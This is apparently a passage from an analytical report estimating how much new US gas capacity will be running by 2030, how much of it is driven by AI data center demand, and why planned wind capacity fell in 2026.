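A gas plant cannot open without a turbine, and manufacturers have sold several years of production in advance. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had a backlog of 116 GW by July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In October it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract (dpa-AFX, *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant*).

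The queue has kept growing since. In December, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company expected 15 to 20 GW of new gas contracts in the fourth quarter, up from an earlier forecast of at least 13 GW, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The company is selling delivery slots for 2030 through 2032. Strazik expects at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which would mean the company had effectively sold out through 2032.

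Its rival Siemens Energy has orders worth 164 billion euros, almost four times its yearly revenue, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy*. That total includes grid equipment and wind turbines, so it is only a rough guide to how long buyers wait for a gas turbine.

GE Vernova is expanding its factories so that it can produce 30 GW of gas turbines a year by 2030. It expects to have installed about 80 percent of the necessary equipment by the end of 2027, although that equipment will take another six to twelve months to reach its planned output. Opening all 60.4 GW by the end of 2030 would require about 14 GW of new plants a year. World turbine production could cover that, but American grid projects have to compete for turbines with data centers and buyers in other countries.

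Whether a project gets its turbine on time depends largely on whether its developer already has a place in the queue. The wait for turbines probably won't delay a plant due in 2029 if its turbine is already on order. A plant due in 2030 that needs a large GE Vernova turbine and hasn't ordered one is probably late already, because crews still have to install and test the turbine after it arrives. A reservation is weaker evidence than an order. Of the 150 GW that Strazik expects, only about 90 GW would be firm backlog, and most of the rest would be reservations.

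SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has placed a firm order for slightly less than 8 GW of equipment for a single site in Ohio, and GE Vernova has collected more than half of the contract value. Even so, shipments will not pick up much until 2028 and 2029. If they slipped by a year or two, a good part of the project would not be running by 2030.

Some developers avoid the queue by using piston engines and smaller turbines. In Martos's data, these engines and simple-cycle turbines make up nearly half of the capacity proposed for data centers, compared with 17 percent of other gas projects worldwide. This suggests that the grid-connected plants in the October total depend more on the large turbines with the longest waits.

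### Cost, labor and pipelines

Martos estimates the cost of the whole US pipeline by assuming $2,000 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants, or about $2 billion for a 1 GW plant, and $1,375 per kilowatt for simple-cycle plants, or about $1.4 billion. Costs are still rising. GE Vernova's new gas contracts are priced 10 to 20 percent above those at the end of 2025, on a comparable basis.

A higher price hurts a project most when its income is already fixed, for example by a contract to sell power at a set rate. Delays can add to the cost, because the developer pays interest for longer before the plant earns anything. Even a project that has its turbine may fall behind for lack of workers, because gas plants and data centers need many of the same electricians, welders and pipefitters, often in the same states and at the same time.

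Fuel supply can also delay a plant. A 1 GW combined-cycle plant that turns 60 percent of its fuel into electricity burns more than 130 million cubic feet of gas a day at full power. If the nearest pipeline has no room, someone has to build a new one, which needs permits and faces opposition of its own. Developers can reduce this risk by building near gas fields. Wiseman describes three related projects, totaling 1.8 GW, that were sited in northern Louisiana because the Haynesville gas field is there. The plants will serve a Meta data center.

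### Financing when power is cheap

Texas has about a third of the planned capacity in the October analysis. S&P Global's *How much new gas capacity does the Texas grid need?* (2026) reports that the Texas grid had record demand in the summer of 2026 but some of its lowest power prices in nearly a decade, and that the investment climate is deterring gas plant construction.

Many power plants in Texas sell into a competitive market, so their owners bear the risk of low prices. A regulated utility in a state such as Georgia faces less risk because it can usually recover approved construction costs from its customers. The same 1 GW plant is therefore more likely to be built if a regulated utility proposes it.

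Texas has offered low-interest loans through a state program, the Texas Energy Fund, but they have not always been enough. S&P Global reported in July 2025 that the energy companies Engie and Howard Midstream had cancelled plants in the state because of equipment constraints, and that developers had later withdrawn three other plants backed by the loans because of costs.

A gas plant is much easier to finance if a data center has promised to buy its power than if it depends on market prices. Chevron, for example, has a 20-year contract to sell Microsoft 2.67 GW from a planned plant in Texas, according to Cleanview. But a plant with such a contract may not go ahead if the data center doesn't.

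### Local opposition

Opposition to data centers can therefore delay gas plants even when nobody objects to the plant itself. Semafor's *Data center demand drives gas development surge* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll in which 75 percent of US voters opposed new data centers in their area.

This opposition has already stopped some projects. Rives and Dlin, writing for S&P Global, report that a developer abandoned a 2,100-acre data center near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia in July 2026, after protests and legal challenges. On July 14, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year. By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays, but six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

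It is unclear how much this will reduce gas construction. Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, said in November that he did not see greater obstacles for US data centers after the midterm elections, and described the debates as typical of infrastructure projects. He isn't neutral, because his company sells the turbines, but it would be among the first to notice cancelled orders.

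### The Texas permit pause

The most important test of political opposition so far was in Texas. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its electricity regulators to audit all data centers trying to connect to the grid, and paused approval of new connections during the audit. On September 21 he extended the pause to environmental permits in a letter to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. This blocked new on-site gas plants, which need an air permit from the commission.

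Two advocacy groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through despite the pause, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story carried by La Nación. The commission said it had suspended them. It then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

On November 3 Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause while legislators wrote stricter rules. But Abbott stays in office until January 19, and in mid-November the commission began approving permits again. The commission said ERCOT had finished collecting the information it needed about effects on communities. ERCOT had heard from 93 percent of 465 projects but had not published its findings, which are due on December 10. Abbott's original order had also limited future approvals to audited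 data centers that follow the governor's directives, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Within days, the commission had approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants, according to Cleanview, bringing the total with permits to about 26 GW. The largest new permit allows the power company VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines, totaling 2,582 MW, at a campus for OpenAI. Cleanview expects another 4 to 8 GW of approvals before Abbott leaves. The high end depends on a December 16 vote on Chevron's plant for Microsoft.

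Hinojosa has said that a governor cannot stop data centers that already have their permits, so a new pause would mainly affect those still waiting. For example, the developer of a campus for Anthropic south of Dallas has a permit for about 490 MW of gas engines but needs 1.6 GW. Cleanview does not think the developer could get a second permit before January 19. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* quotes TD Cowen analysts who think the late approvals may increase pressure on Hinojosa to take a firm stand.

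The permit pause probably matters little for the October total. It lasted about two months, and most of the plants it held up are off-grid ones that the analysis leaves out. The earlier halt to grid connections could matter more, because developers of grid-connected plants are counting on data centers to use some of their power. The off-grid plants also faced obstacles besides permits, since most of those that already had one were still not under construction.

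### A worked example

If developers cancel 2.9 percent of the remaining capacity each year for four years, the 60.4 GW becomes 60.4 × 0.971⁴, or about 54 GW. This calculation slightly overstates cancellations at that rate, because a plant that opens in 2027 can no longer be cancelled in 2028.

Next, suppose that a fifth of the surviving capacity opens after 2030, which leaves 43 GW. That fraction is loosely based on an earlier Environmental Defense Fund brief, which found that developers delayed 12.8 GW, or just over 20 percent, of the clean capacity due in 2025, without cancelling any of it.

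The comparison could make the estimate too high or too low. Many of the delayed clean projects were due to open the next year, whereas a gas plant due in 2027 could be three years late and still be running by the end of 2030. But gas plants can wait years for a turbine, which solar farms and batteries don't need. A share of 20 percent seems reasonable for the whole list, with most of the late plants due in 2029 or 2030.

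Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumption | New gas capacity running at the end of 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Every plant opens on time | 60 |
| Developers cancel 2.9 percent a year | 54 |
| Developers cancel 2.9 percent a year, and a fifth of the rest is late | 43 |
| Developers cancel 10 percent a year, and a fifth of the rest is late | 32 |
| Only 30 percent of the capacity opens, as in RAND's estimate | 18 |

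The last row is too pessimistic if close to 35 GW of the listed capacity is already under construction. The first two rows are too optimistic because they assume that no project is late. Estimating separately for projects at different stages gives a total similar to the middle rows. If 35 GW is under construction and 90 percent of it opens by 2030, along with a third of the other 25 GW, the total is about 40 GW.

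The last step is to subtract retirements. If 43 GW of new plants open and 20 GW close, the fleet would grow by 23 GW. If owners keep delaying closures, perhaps only half as much would close, and the fleet would grow by 33 GW. These increases are 4 to 6 percent of EIA's 515 GW. If only 32 GW of new plants open, the fleet would grow by 2 to 4 percent.

Off-grid plants and any that developers have put on the list since August would add to this total. A few of those could open by 2030 if they use engines or already have turbines reserved.

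### How this compares with forecasts

FERC's figures are the closest thing to an independent check. The American Energy Alliance reports that FERC expected 44.9 GW of proposed gas capacity and rated 22.7 GW of it as high-probability. It reports that FERC also expected 12.7 GW of retirements through November 2028. If the additions cover the same period, roughly three years, the high-probability plants would add about 7.6 GW a year. At that pace, they would add about 33 GW from August 2026 to the end of 2030, near the bottom of the 30 to 45 GW range. But FERC made its estimate before most of the 2026 increase in plans, so it may be somewhat low.

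Thomas's estimate gives a similar total by a different method. If 20 to 25 percent of Global Energy Monitor's 378 GW opened over a decade, owners would add 7.6 to 9.5 GW a year, or 33 to 41 GW by the end of 2030. That total includes off-grid plants, so the grid-connected part would be smaller. It also assumes an even pace of openings, which is a simplification, and Thomas did not offer it as a forecast for 2030.

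Growth will be slow in the short term. The gas fleet grew by 5.3 GW in the year to September 2026, according to UA.News' *US renewables could overtake gas in installed capacity in 2027*. Projections based on EIA data put it at about 518 GW by the end of August 2027, only 3 GW more than in April 2026. Most of the new plants would have to open in the last three years or so of the decade. If owners open 5 GW in the year to August 2027, reaching 43 GW would take about 11 GW a year after that, more than twice what they installed in 2025. This late schedule is the main reason to take delays seriously, since a plant due in late 2030 could miss the deadline if it opens just a few months late.

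EIA's latest long-term outlook, from April 2026, is of limited use for this estimate. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) presentation shows gas, solar and wind capacity growing the most through 2050, but it gives no figure for gas capacity in 2030. The accompanying *AEO2026 Narrative* (2026) describes the outlook as "not a set of predictions". The outlook's eleven scenarios differ in their assumptions about economic growth, fuel supply, technology costs and policy.

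The outlook's data tables cover several scenarios, so it helps to know which one a 2030 gas figure comes from. The baseline assumes that the laws and regulations of December 2025 stay in place, including greenhouse gas limits on power plants that the Trump administration had proposed to repeal. One alternative scenario removes those limits, and another assumes higher electricity demand from data centers. The baseline may well show less new gas capacity than either alternative.

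## Judging how much of the increase is due to AI

The EIA list shows who plans to operate a gas plant, but not who will buy its power. The plant questions in EIA's annual survey cover details such as location, the owner of the power lines the plant connects to and an industry code, but not customers. The industry code helps a little. Plants built to sell electricity generally use code 22, so a different code could indicate a plant that a data center company built mainly for itself. But a utility's plant would get code 22 even if one data center used all its power. When EIA proposed renewing its surveys in August 2025, its list of changes did not include a question about customers.

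The 44 percent rise therefore can't by itself show that AI caused the new plans. Other evidence suggests that data centers account for roughly half of the grid-connected gas capacity likely to open by 2030, with a plausible range of 40 to 70 percent. AI probably accounts for about three-quarters of the data centers' share.

### AI, other computing and other new demand

Most data center electricity still goes to ordinary computing, such as websites and business software. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research organization for the power industry, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) that AI uses 15 to 25 percent of data center electricity.

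AI's share of the growth is much larger. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. (A terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours.) They expect the number of AI servers to rise from 4.2 million to nearly 19 million. If all of those servers drew about 2 kilowatts, the average for the most common type in 2030, they would use about 330 TWh that year, or 380 TWh with cooling and power losses. The same calculation for 2024, at just under 1 kilowatt per server, gives 40 TWh. AI servers would account for about 340 of the 457 TWh of growth, or roughly three-quarters. This estimate is crude because it applies one average to several types of server, but its 2024 figure is 21 percent of all data center use that year,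 which fits EPRI's range.

Data centers are also only one source of new electricity demand. Smith and colleagues attribute 33 percent of the growth in demand from 2024 to 2030 to data centers. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, puts their share at more than 40 percent for the next five years, and the consulting firm McKinsey puts it at about 70 percent for 2025 to 2030.

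The gap between 33 and 70 percent comes mostly from demand outside data centers, which grows by 926 TWh in the Berkeley calculation and only about 200 TWh in McKinsey's. Both sources have data centers adding around 450 TWh. Smith and colleagues got the 926 TWh by subtracting their own data center estimate from a forecast of total demand by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Other demand would then have to grow by about 3.7 percent a year, while total demand grew by only 0.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, according to EPRI. If the reliability forecast includes more data center demand than the Berkeley researchers expect, their subtraction counts the excess as other demand. The 33 percent is therefore probably too low.

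### Three ways to connect gas plants with data centers

The simplest method is to count the plants that have a named data center as their main customer. By this method, data centers account for half of the gas capacity in development in Martos's data, but only a third of the capacity under construction. In Texas they account for 77 of 122 GW in development. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) gives a similar count of 74 plants.

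Anyone can check such a count against permits and contracts, but it can be too high because it includes speculative projects, or too low because it leaves out plants that a utility builds because dozens of data centers are joining its grid. The omission is especially serious for the October analysis, which covers only grid-connected plants.

Comparing gas plans with demand forecasts region by region can include plants that have no named customer. S&P Global (2026) reports that planned gas capacity on the main Texas grid rose from 12 to 49 GW in two years, and attributes the rise to industrial and data center demand. In the parts of the West without a regional grid operator, planned gas capacity quadrupled in one year. But gas plans and data centers can grow in the same place for separate reasons, and Texas also has cheap gas, new factories and a growing population.

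State borders also complicate the comparison. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, describes a medium scenario from EPRI in which data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity in eight states by 2030. Those eight don't include Texas, Louisiana or Pennsylvania, the leading states for planned fossil plants. This is weak evidence against a link between data centers and the planned plants, because Texas uses so much electricity that even very large data centers are a modest share of it. A plant in Pennsylvania can also supply data centers in Virginia, since both states belong to PJM, a regional grid that covers all or part of 13 states.

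Modeling is the only direct way to estimate what companies would have built without the data centers. Researchers use a model to find the cheapest set of power plants for a given level of demand, then run it again with less data center demand and compare the results. Blanford and colleagues find that, under current policy, gas meets most of the added demand from data centers. In their high-demand scenario, companies build gas plants more than twice as fast as they have recently.

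In EPRI's 2024 analysis, wind and solar still had their full federal tax credits and met more of the growth in demand than in the newer results. So a good part of the gas in those results comes from data center demand and federal policy acting together. Any split between the two would be arbitrary, because removing either would remove much of the gas.

Models also show that extra demand doesn't always require new plants. EUCI, an energy training company, describes an EIA scenario in which electricity demand grows faster than expected. Gas generation rises by 7.3 percent from 2025 to 2027 instead of 1.7 percent, and coal declines by 5 percent instead of 9.3 percent. Few new gas plants can open in two years, so most of the extra power would have to come from existing plants running more. (EUCI describes the coal figures as plant closures, but the 68 billion kilowatt-hours it gives for the 9.3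 percent only makes sense as a fall in generation.)

Model results depend heavily on assumptions about policy and cost, and a least-cost model can miss developers' willingness to pay more for speed. EPRI did not distinguish between on-site plants and plants on the grid, so its gas results are not directly comparable with the 60.4 GW.

### Entergy's plants for Meta

The link to AI is unusually clear in Louisiana. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the state's utility regulators approved three 754 MW gas plants that the utility Entergy wanted to build for a Meta data center. In March 2026 Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more plants. Fortune (2026) describes the data center campus, called Hyperion, as an AI hub.

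The seven new plants total more than 5.2 GW, and all ten total about 7.5 GW, according to the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). That would increase the state's generating capacity by more than 30 percent. Meta also agreed to fund up to 2.5 GW of solar and battery storage and about 240 miles of high-voltage lines.

Counting named customers works well here, as long as the compiler reads the agreements. Entergy is building two of the first three plants in Richland Parish, near the data center, and the third at its existing Waterford site in St. Charles Parish, at the other end of the state. A compiler who looked only for gas plants next to data centers would miss the third plant. All ten plants would look like ordinary utility plants on the EIA list.

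A regional comparison would show gas plans and electricity demand rising together in Louisiana, but it could not separate Meta's effect from that of the state's large chemical industry. It is hard to believe that Entergy would have expanded the state's capacity by 30 percent without Meta. It might still have built one or two of the plants to replace old ones or supply factories, and it says the first three will benefit all its customers. So most, but not necessarily all, of the 7.5 GW is due to AI.

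This one customer could account for more than a quarter of the 44 percent increase. The first three plants won approval before December 2025, so they were probably already in the 41.8 GW. The agreement on the other seven came afterward. EIA instructs companies to report such decisions as soon as practical, without waiting for the next annual survey. If Entergy reported all seven with start dates through 2030, they would make up 28 percent of the 18.6 GW increase. Anyone with the August file could check this by searching for Entergy's planned plants in Louisiana.

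### Plants that replace coal

In early 2025, Martos found that about 27 GW of the gas capacity in development, nearly a third of the total, would replace or convert coal plants. If a utility closes a 1 GW coal plant and opens a 1 GW gas plant on the same site, counting named customers correctly attributes none of the new plant to data centers. A regional comparison could easily attribute it to them by mistake, because coal replacements and conversions made up more than half of the gas capacity in development in PJM, the region that includes Northern Virginia's data centers. In a model without data centers, the utility would probably still build the gas plant, although actual data center demand might lead it to keep the coal plant open longer.

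The Homer City gas plant in Pennsylvania, which is on Cleanview's map, could count as both a coal replacement and a data center plant. It makes more sense to attribute it to data centers, because the coal plant has already closed and the developers expect a data center campus to use the power. The old coal site mainly explains why they chose that location.

Coal replacement probably explains little of the recent increase. Even if all 27 GW were still in development, that would be only 7 percent of Martos's latest total of 378 GW. Coal retirements were also very low in 2025, so owners had little to replace that year. Some of the new gas plants may still be meant to replace coal plants that close later in the decade.

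### Forecasts of data center demand

Forecasts of how much electricity American data centers will use in 2030 differ by a factor of two:

| Forecast | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, low | 380 | Developers finish most data centers under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning |
| International Energy Agency, from The Straits Times | 426 | Chip and server shipments follow expectations from early 2025 |
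| Smith and colleagues | 649 | Shipments follow expectations from late 2025, and AI servers last five years on average |
| EPRI, high | 790 | Developers finish everything under construction or in advanced planning, and 30% of projects in early planning |

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, used a method much like that of Smith and colleagues, who attribute the 223 TWh difference to changed expectations about shipments. Smith and colleagues' figure is better because it is more recent, but their range is still wide, from 521 to 843 TWh. The most important uncertainty is how hard AI servers work when answering users' questions. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 these servers run at 20 percent of their computing capability on average and draw 20 percent of their maximum power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent increases the total to 782 TWh.

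The researchers also make the questionable assumption that all of the world's custom AI chips are installed in the United States, because they have no data on how many are elsewhere. Reducing chip shipments by 15 percent, partly to allow for this, lowers the 2030 figure to 578 TWh.

EPRI's high forecast is 17 percent of US electricity, and the Berkeley figure is 11.8 percent. These percentages aren't comparable, because the Berkeley figure is a share of a much larger forecast of total US electricity use. EPRI's 790 TWh would be about 14 percent of that total.

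Converting energy to capacity causes more trouble. The 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW over the year, but Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers would need 148 GW of grid connections, because they use only about half of the capacity they request. Comparing those 148 GW of connections with 60.4 GW of gas plants would greatly exaggerate the shortfall. EPRI (2026) gives 45 to 94 GW for 2030, which is close to the average power in its scenarios. McKinsey projects that data center demand will rise from 34 GW in 2025 to between 81 and 114 GW in 2030.

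### Moody's estimate of new supply

Moody's Ratings, a credit rating agency, estimates that the data centers will need 45 GW of new generating capacity through 2030, according to The Straits Times' *America's AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows*. The estimate is based on the IEA's figure of 426 TWh. More than 30 GW would burn gas, and most of the rest would be solar and storage. About 30 percent of the total, or 13.5 GW, would be behind the meter.

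The October analysis leaves out off-grid plants, so only the grid-connected part of the 30 GW is comparable with it. If all of the behind-the-meter supply burns gas, subtracting its 13.5 GW leaves about 17 GW of gas plants on the grid for data centers. If none of it does, the figure is about 30 GW. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports Cleanview's finding that gas dominates behind-the-meter supply, so the figure is probably closer to 17 GW.

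Dividing by 60.4 GW gives a share of 28 to 50 percent. But Moody's estimated what companies will build, while the 60.4 GW is only what developers plan to build, so it is fairer to divide by the capacity likely to be running in 2030. Using the 43 GW from the earlier example, the share is 40 to 70 percent. Using the full range of 30 to 45 GW, it is 38 to 100 percent.

The IEA forecast behind Moody's estimate is probably too low. It projects that data center use will grow by about 240 TWh from 2024 to 2030, compared with 457 TWh in the Berkeley study. Scaling up Moody's gas figures in proportion gives 32 to 57 GW on the grid, and the top of that range is more than developers are likely to open for all customers combined. If demand grows that fast, existing plants will have to run more, or some data centers will have to wait. The older IEA forecast makes the share look too small, but the dominance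 of gas behind the meter suggests the lower end of the range, so about half is a sensible working figure.

Data centers' share of the 18.6 GW increase could be quite different. Moody's estimate covers plants that developers had already planned by December 2025 as well as new ones, so dividing it by 18.6 GW would not give that share. The share may well be more than half, given the size of the Entergy agreement, but only a plant-by-plant check could establish that.

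### Duplicate requests

A developer planning one data center often asks several utilities for power because it doesn't know which can connect it first. Suppose a developer plans a 1 GW campus and applies to four utilities in different states. Only one will supply the campus, so each utility should add 0.25 GW to its forecast on average. But a utility usually can't see the other applications. If each assumes it has a 50 percent chance of supplying the campus, their forecasts add up to 2 GW, twice what the campus needs.

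The clearest evidence of inflated requests comes from Ohio. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that requests to the utility Ohio Power fell by more than half, from over 30 GW to 13 GW, after it introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money. Besides duplicates, the requests that disappeared may have included speculative ones and real projects that applicants could no longer afford. Many utilities and grid operators are now adopting similar financial requirements.

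Requests can overstate demand even when every project is real. New data centers take several years to reach full use, and their peak demand is usually well below the maximum they announce, according to EPRI. Marshall also cites a finding by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may be delayed or never built.

Forecasts based on chip shipments mostly avoid duplication, because a company can install a chip in only one place. EPRI's project-based forecasts are more prone to it, although EPRI counts only a minority of the projects in early planning. Regional comparisons are the most prone to it, since they often rely on utilities' own forecasts.

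If a utility proposes a gas plant because of duplicate requests, the plan is still due to AI in one sense, because expected AI demand led to it. But the data center may open in another state, and the utility would then have to find other customers for the plant, delay it or cancel it. So the share of gas plans that AI has prompted is probably larger than the share of finished plants that AI will use.

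### Other causes of the gas plans

In late 2025 S&P Global attributed the growth in planned fossil capacity mainly to data centers and, "to a lesser degree", to population shifts, new factories and the electrification of vehicles and buildings. Electric vehicles will probably matter more later. They used 12 TWh in 2024, compared with 184 TWh for data centers, and Blanford and colleagues do not expect them to overtake data centers nationally until the mid-to-late 2030s. EPRI's *Regional Load Growth and Power Sector Decarbonization* also finds that data centers drive most near-term demand growth and electric transport contributes most in the longer run.

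Part of the recent growth is also a recovery from an unusually low level. Taylor and Reolfi found about 47 GW of planned fossil capacity in 2016, years before the current AI boom, and about a third of that in 2022. The roughly 85 GW planned in mid-2026 is more than five times the 2022 level but less than twice the 2016 level. Comparisons that start in 2022 or 2023 therefore tend to overstate how much of the rise is due to AI.

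Government policy has also helped gas. Taylor and Reolfi point to the repeal of greenhouse gas rules, the early end of tax credits for wind and solar, and planning methods that favor plants whose output operators can control. Federal regulators also approved a PJM plan to speed up grid connections for projects that are ready to build. Martos said the plan could put gas plants ahead of wind and solar. S&P Global (2026) attributes the recent surge of gas in grid connection queues to policy changes, grid reforms and rising demand, including from AI data centers.

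## Explaining the 34% fall in planned wind capacity

Planned wind capacity fell by about 9.4 GW between December 2025 and August 2026. At least 6.3 GW left the list in that period because the wind farms opened. Roughly 5 GW more seems to have left the list for other reasons, probably mostly cancellations. New proposals replaced only some of the capacity that left.

### The gigawatts behind the percentage

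*The State of Clean Power in Q4 2025* (Taylor and Shok, 2026), another count of the same EIA data, lists 21.7 GW of planned onshore wind and 5.9 GW of planned offshore wind at the end of 2025, or 27.6 GW in total. A 33.9 percent fall from that total would be 9.4 GW, leaving 18.2 GW. These figures could be off by about a gigawatt because the October analysis stops at 2030 and may measure capacity slightly differently.

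All of the fall came after March. *The State of Clean Power in Q1 2026* (Taylor, Shok and Vining, 2026) reports that planned onshore wind rose by 2.4 GW in the first quarter. Because 0.6 GW opened and 0.2 GW was cancelled in that time, developers must have added about 3.2 GW of new projects. Planned offshore wind did not change.

Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar* uses U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) data to list the plants that opened from January to June. They include 5.5 GW of onshore wind, of which 3.65 GW is SunZia, a pair of wind farms in New Mexico. The EIA already expected SunZia to open in 2026, so it would have been in the December total. Its opening removed capacity equal to nearly 40 percent of the net fall. Vineyard Wind, an offshore project near Massachusetts, adds a little over 0.8 GW.

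| Change in planned wind capacity | GW |
|---|---|
| Planned in December 2025 | 27.6 |
| Onshore additions, January to March | +3.2 |
| Wind farms that opened, January to June | −6.3 |
| Cancellations, January to March | −0.2 |
| All other changes, April to August | −6.1 |
| Planned in August 2026 | 18.2 |

The 6.1 GW is what remains after subtracting the other rows. It combines cancellations, delays past 2030 and EIA's corrections, minus any new proposals after March. It also includes wind farms that opened in July and August, and possibly Revolution Wind, an offshore project of about 0.7 GW that developers finished in 2026. If these projects account for about 1 GW, about 5 GW remains, or 18 percent of the December total.

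Delays past 2030 probably explain only a small part of the fall. Developers had planned 11.7 GW of onshore wind for 2026, but Storrow (2026), in *Wind blows by Trump's rants*, reports that they are on track to install about 10 GW of wind in total, including 1.5 GW offshore. So about 3 GW of onshore wind is running late. If it opens in 2027 or 2028, the total through 2030 stays the same. *Clean Power Quarterly* (2026), from the American Clean Power Association, the industry's trade group, reports 59.5 GW of delayed wind, solar and battery projects, and 79 percent of that capacity has a new opening date before 2030. Only a unit-by-unit check of the EIA files could show how much of the 5 GW developers have cancelled.

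The shortage of new projects may matter more in the long run. The trade group found that only one onshore wind project, of 300 MW, reached advanced development in the first quarter. A project at that stage has a buyer, a firm equipment order or a utility planning to own it. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, reports that developers planned to install 20 GW of wind in 2026 and 2027. That would leave less than 8 GW of the December total for after 2027.

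At the end of September, EIA data showed 9.4 GW of wind due within twelve months, according to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*. That is about half of the 18.2 GW planned. If developers keep to their schedules and propose few new projects, planned wind capacity could therefore fall by about half by late 2027 without any cancellations.

### Why planned solar stayed flat

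Solar developers cancelled more capacity than wind developers did, but they also proposed much more. In the first quarter of 2026, they cancelled 4.7 GW and finished 4.4 GW, yet planned solar capacity still rose by 3.4 GW. They must therefore have proposed about 12.5 GW of new capacity, roughly four times as much as onshore wind developers did.

A smaller share of solar capacity than of wind capacity also left the planned list because it opened. The 11.5 GW of solar farms that opened by June was about 10 percent of the solar capacity planned in December, while the wind farms that opened were 23 percent of planned wind capacity.

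Project size is part of the difference between solar and wind. The 207 solar farms that opened in the first half of the year averaged 55 MW, while the seven onshore wind farms other than SunZia averaged 260 MW. Eric Gimon of Energy Innovation, a think tank that supports clean energy, told Inside Climate News that small and mid-size solar projects are easier to build and have many more possible sites.

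Planned battery capacity fell by 0.8 GW in the first quarter, to 65.1 GW. In the trade group's narrower count, which covers only projects in advanced development or under construction, it rose by 17 percent. Both can be true because developers can drop early projects while moving others toward construction. Batteries remain eligible for a federal tax credit through 2032.

### Cancellations of clean power

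In 2025 developers cancelled 13.1 of the 281.7 GW of clean capacity planned at the start of the year, or 4.7 percent, against 2.9 percent for fossil plants, according to Taylor and Reolfi. The clean total hides a large difference between wind and solar:

| Technology | Cancelled in 2025 (GW) | Share of plans | Cancelled in first quarter of 2026 (GW) | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 4.6 | 4% | 4.7 | 4% |
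| Batteries | 4.9 | 7% | 3.1 | 5% |
| Onshore wind | 2.9 | 12% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Offshore wind | 1.0 | 14% | 0 | 0% |
| Natural gas | 1.5 | 3% | 0.6 | 1% |

(The 2025 figures come from Taylor and Shok's earlier brief, which has a slightly higher clean total of 13.4 GW.)

Solar developers cancelled as much in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Reporting may explain some of that, because EIA seems to record more cancellations in the first quarter. That pattern makes the low figure for onshore wind cancellations more striking. Developers may have already dropped their weakest wind projects in 2025, or some cancellations may have reached the list only after March.

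Wiseman cites similar totals from the research firm Industrial Info Resources, with 10 GW of solar, 3.75 GW of wind and 9 GW of batteries cancelled since January 2025. Wiseman links the cancellations to the withdrawal of federal support, which plausibly caused many of them. But developers also cancel projects in ordinary years, and some of these projects would have failed anyway.

### Federal policy in 2025

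President Trump stopped new federal approvals for wind projects in a memorandum on January 20, 2025. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the halt that December.

In July, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act cut short the tax credits for wind and solar, which had been due to start phasing out no earlier than 2032. To qualify, a project had to start construction by July 4, 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. A wind farm that started construction in June 2026 could open in 2029 and still receive the credit, but one that started in August 2026 would have less than 17 months to finish.

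These deadlines encouraged developers to start early. In the first half of 2026, companies announced 82 clean energy projects, with more total investment and capacity than those announced in all of 2025, according to T&D World's *Clean Energy Project Trends Uncertain as Federal Tax Credits Phase Out* (2026). The figures come from E2, a business group that supports clean energy. The World Resources Institute expects projects that secured the credits in time to keep some wind and solar construction going through the end of the decade.

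The law probably explains much of the drop in wind plans after 2027, but it can't explain why wind fell while solar held steady, because solar faces the same deadlines. Permits are a more likely explanation for that difference. In 2025 the Interior Department added reviews and restrictions for wind and solar, which delayed approvals on federal land and also on private land, where a project may still need a federal wildlife or wetlands permit. Wind developers had two further problems, because offshore wind farms stand in federal waters and tall turbines can interfere with military radar.

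### Offshore wind and the courts

The Trump administration halted construction of five offshore wind farms in 2025. Vineyard Wind was about 95 percent complete when a court allowed work to resume, and Sunrise Wind, off New York, was 45 percent complete. Chivers (2026), in *US renewables boom despite Trump attacks*, reported the fifth ruling against the administration on February 2, 2026, and all five projects could restart.

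These rulings probably made planned wind capacity fall faster, because they let developers finish projects that would otherwise have stayed on the list.

The government then tried paying companies to give up offshore wind. ABC News' *Wind power will continue to grow* describes a $928 million agreement that the Interior Department reached with the French energy company TotalEnergies in March 2026. TotalEnergies promised to invest that sum in American fossil fuels and to develop no new offshore wind in the country. In return, the government would refund what the company had paid for its offshore leases. Wiseman puts such payments to offshore developers at $2.7 billion by July. Seven states have sued over the TotalEnergies deal.

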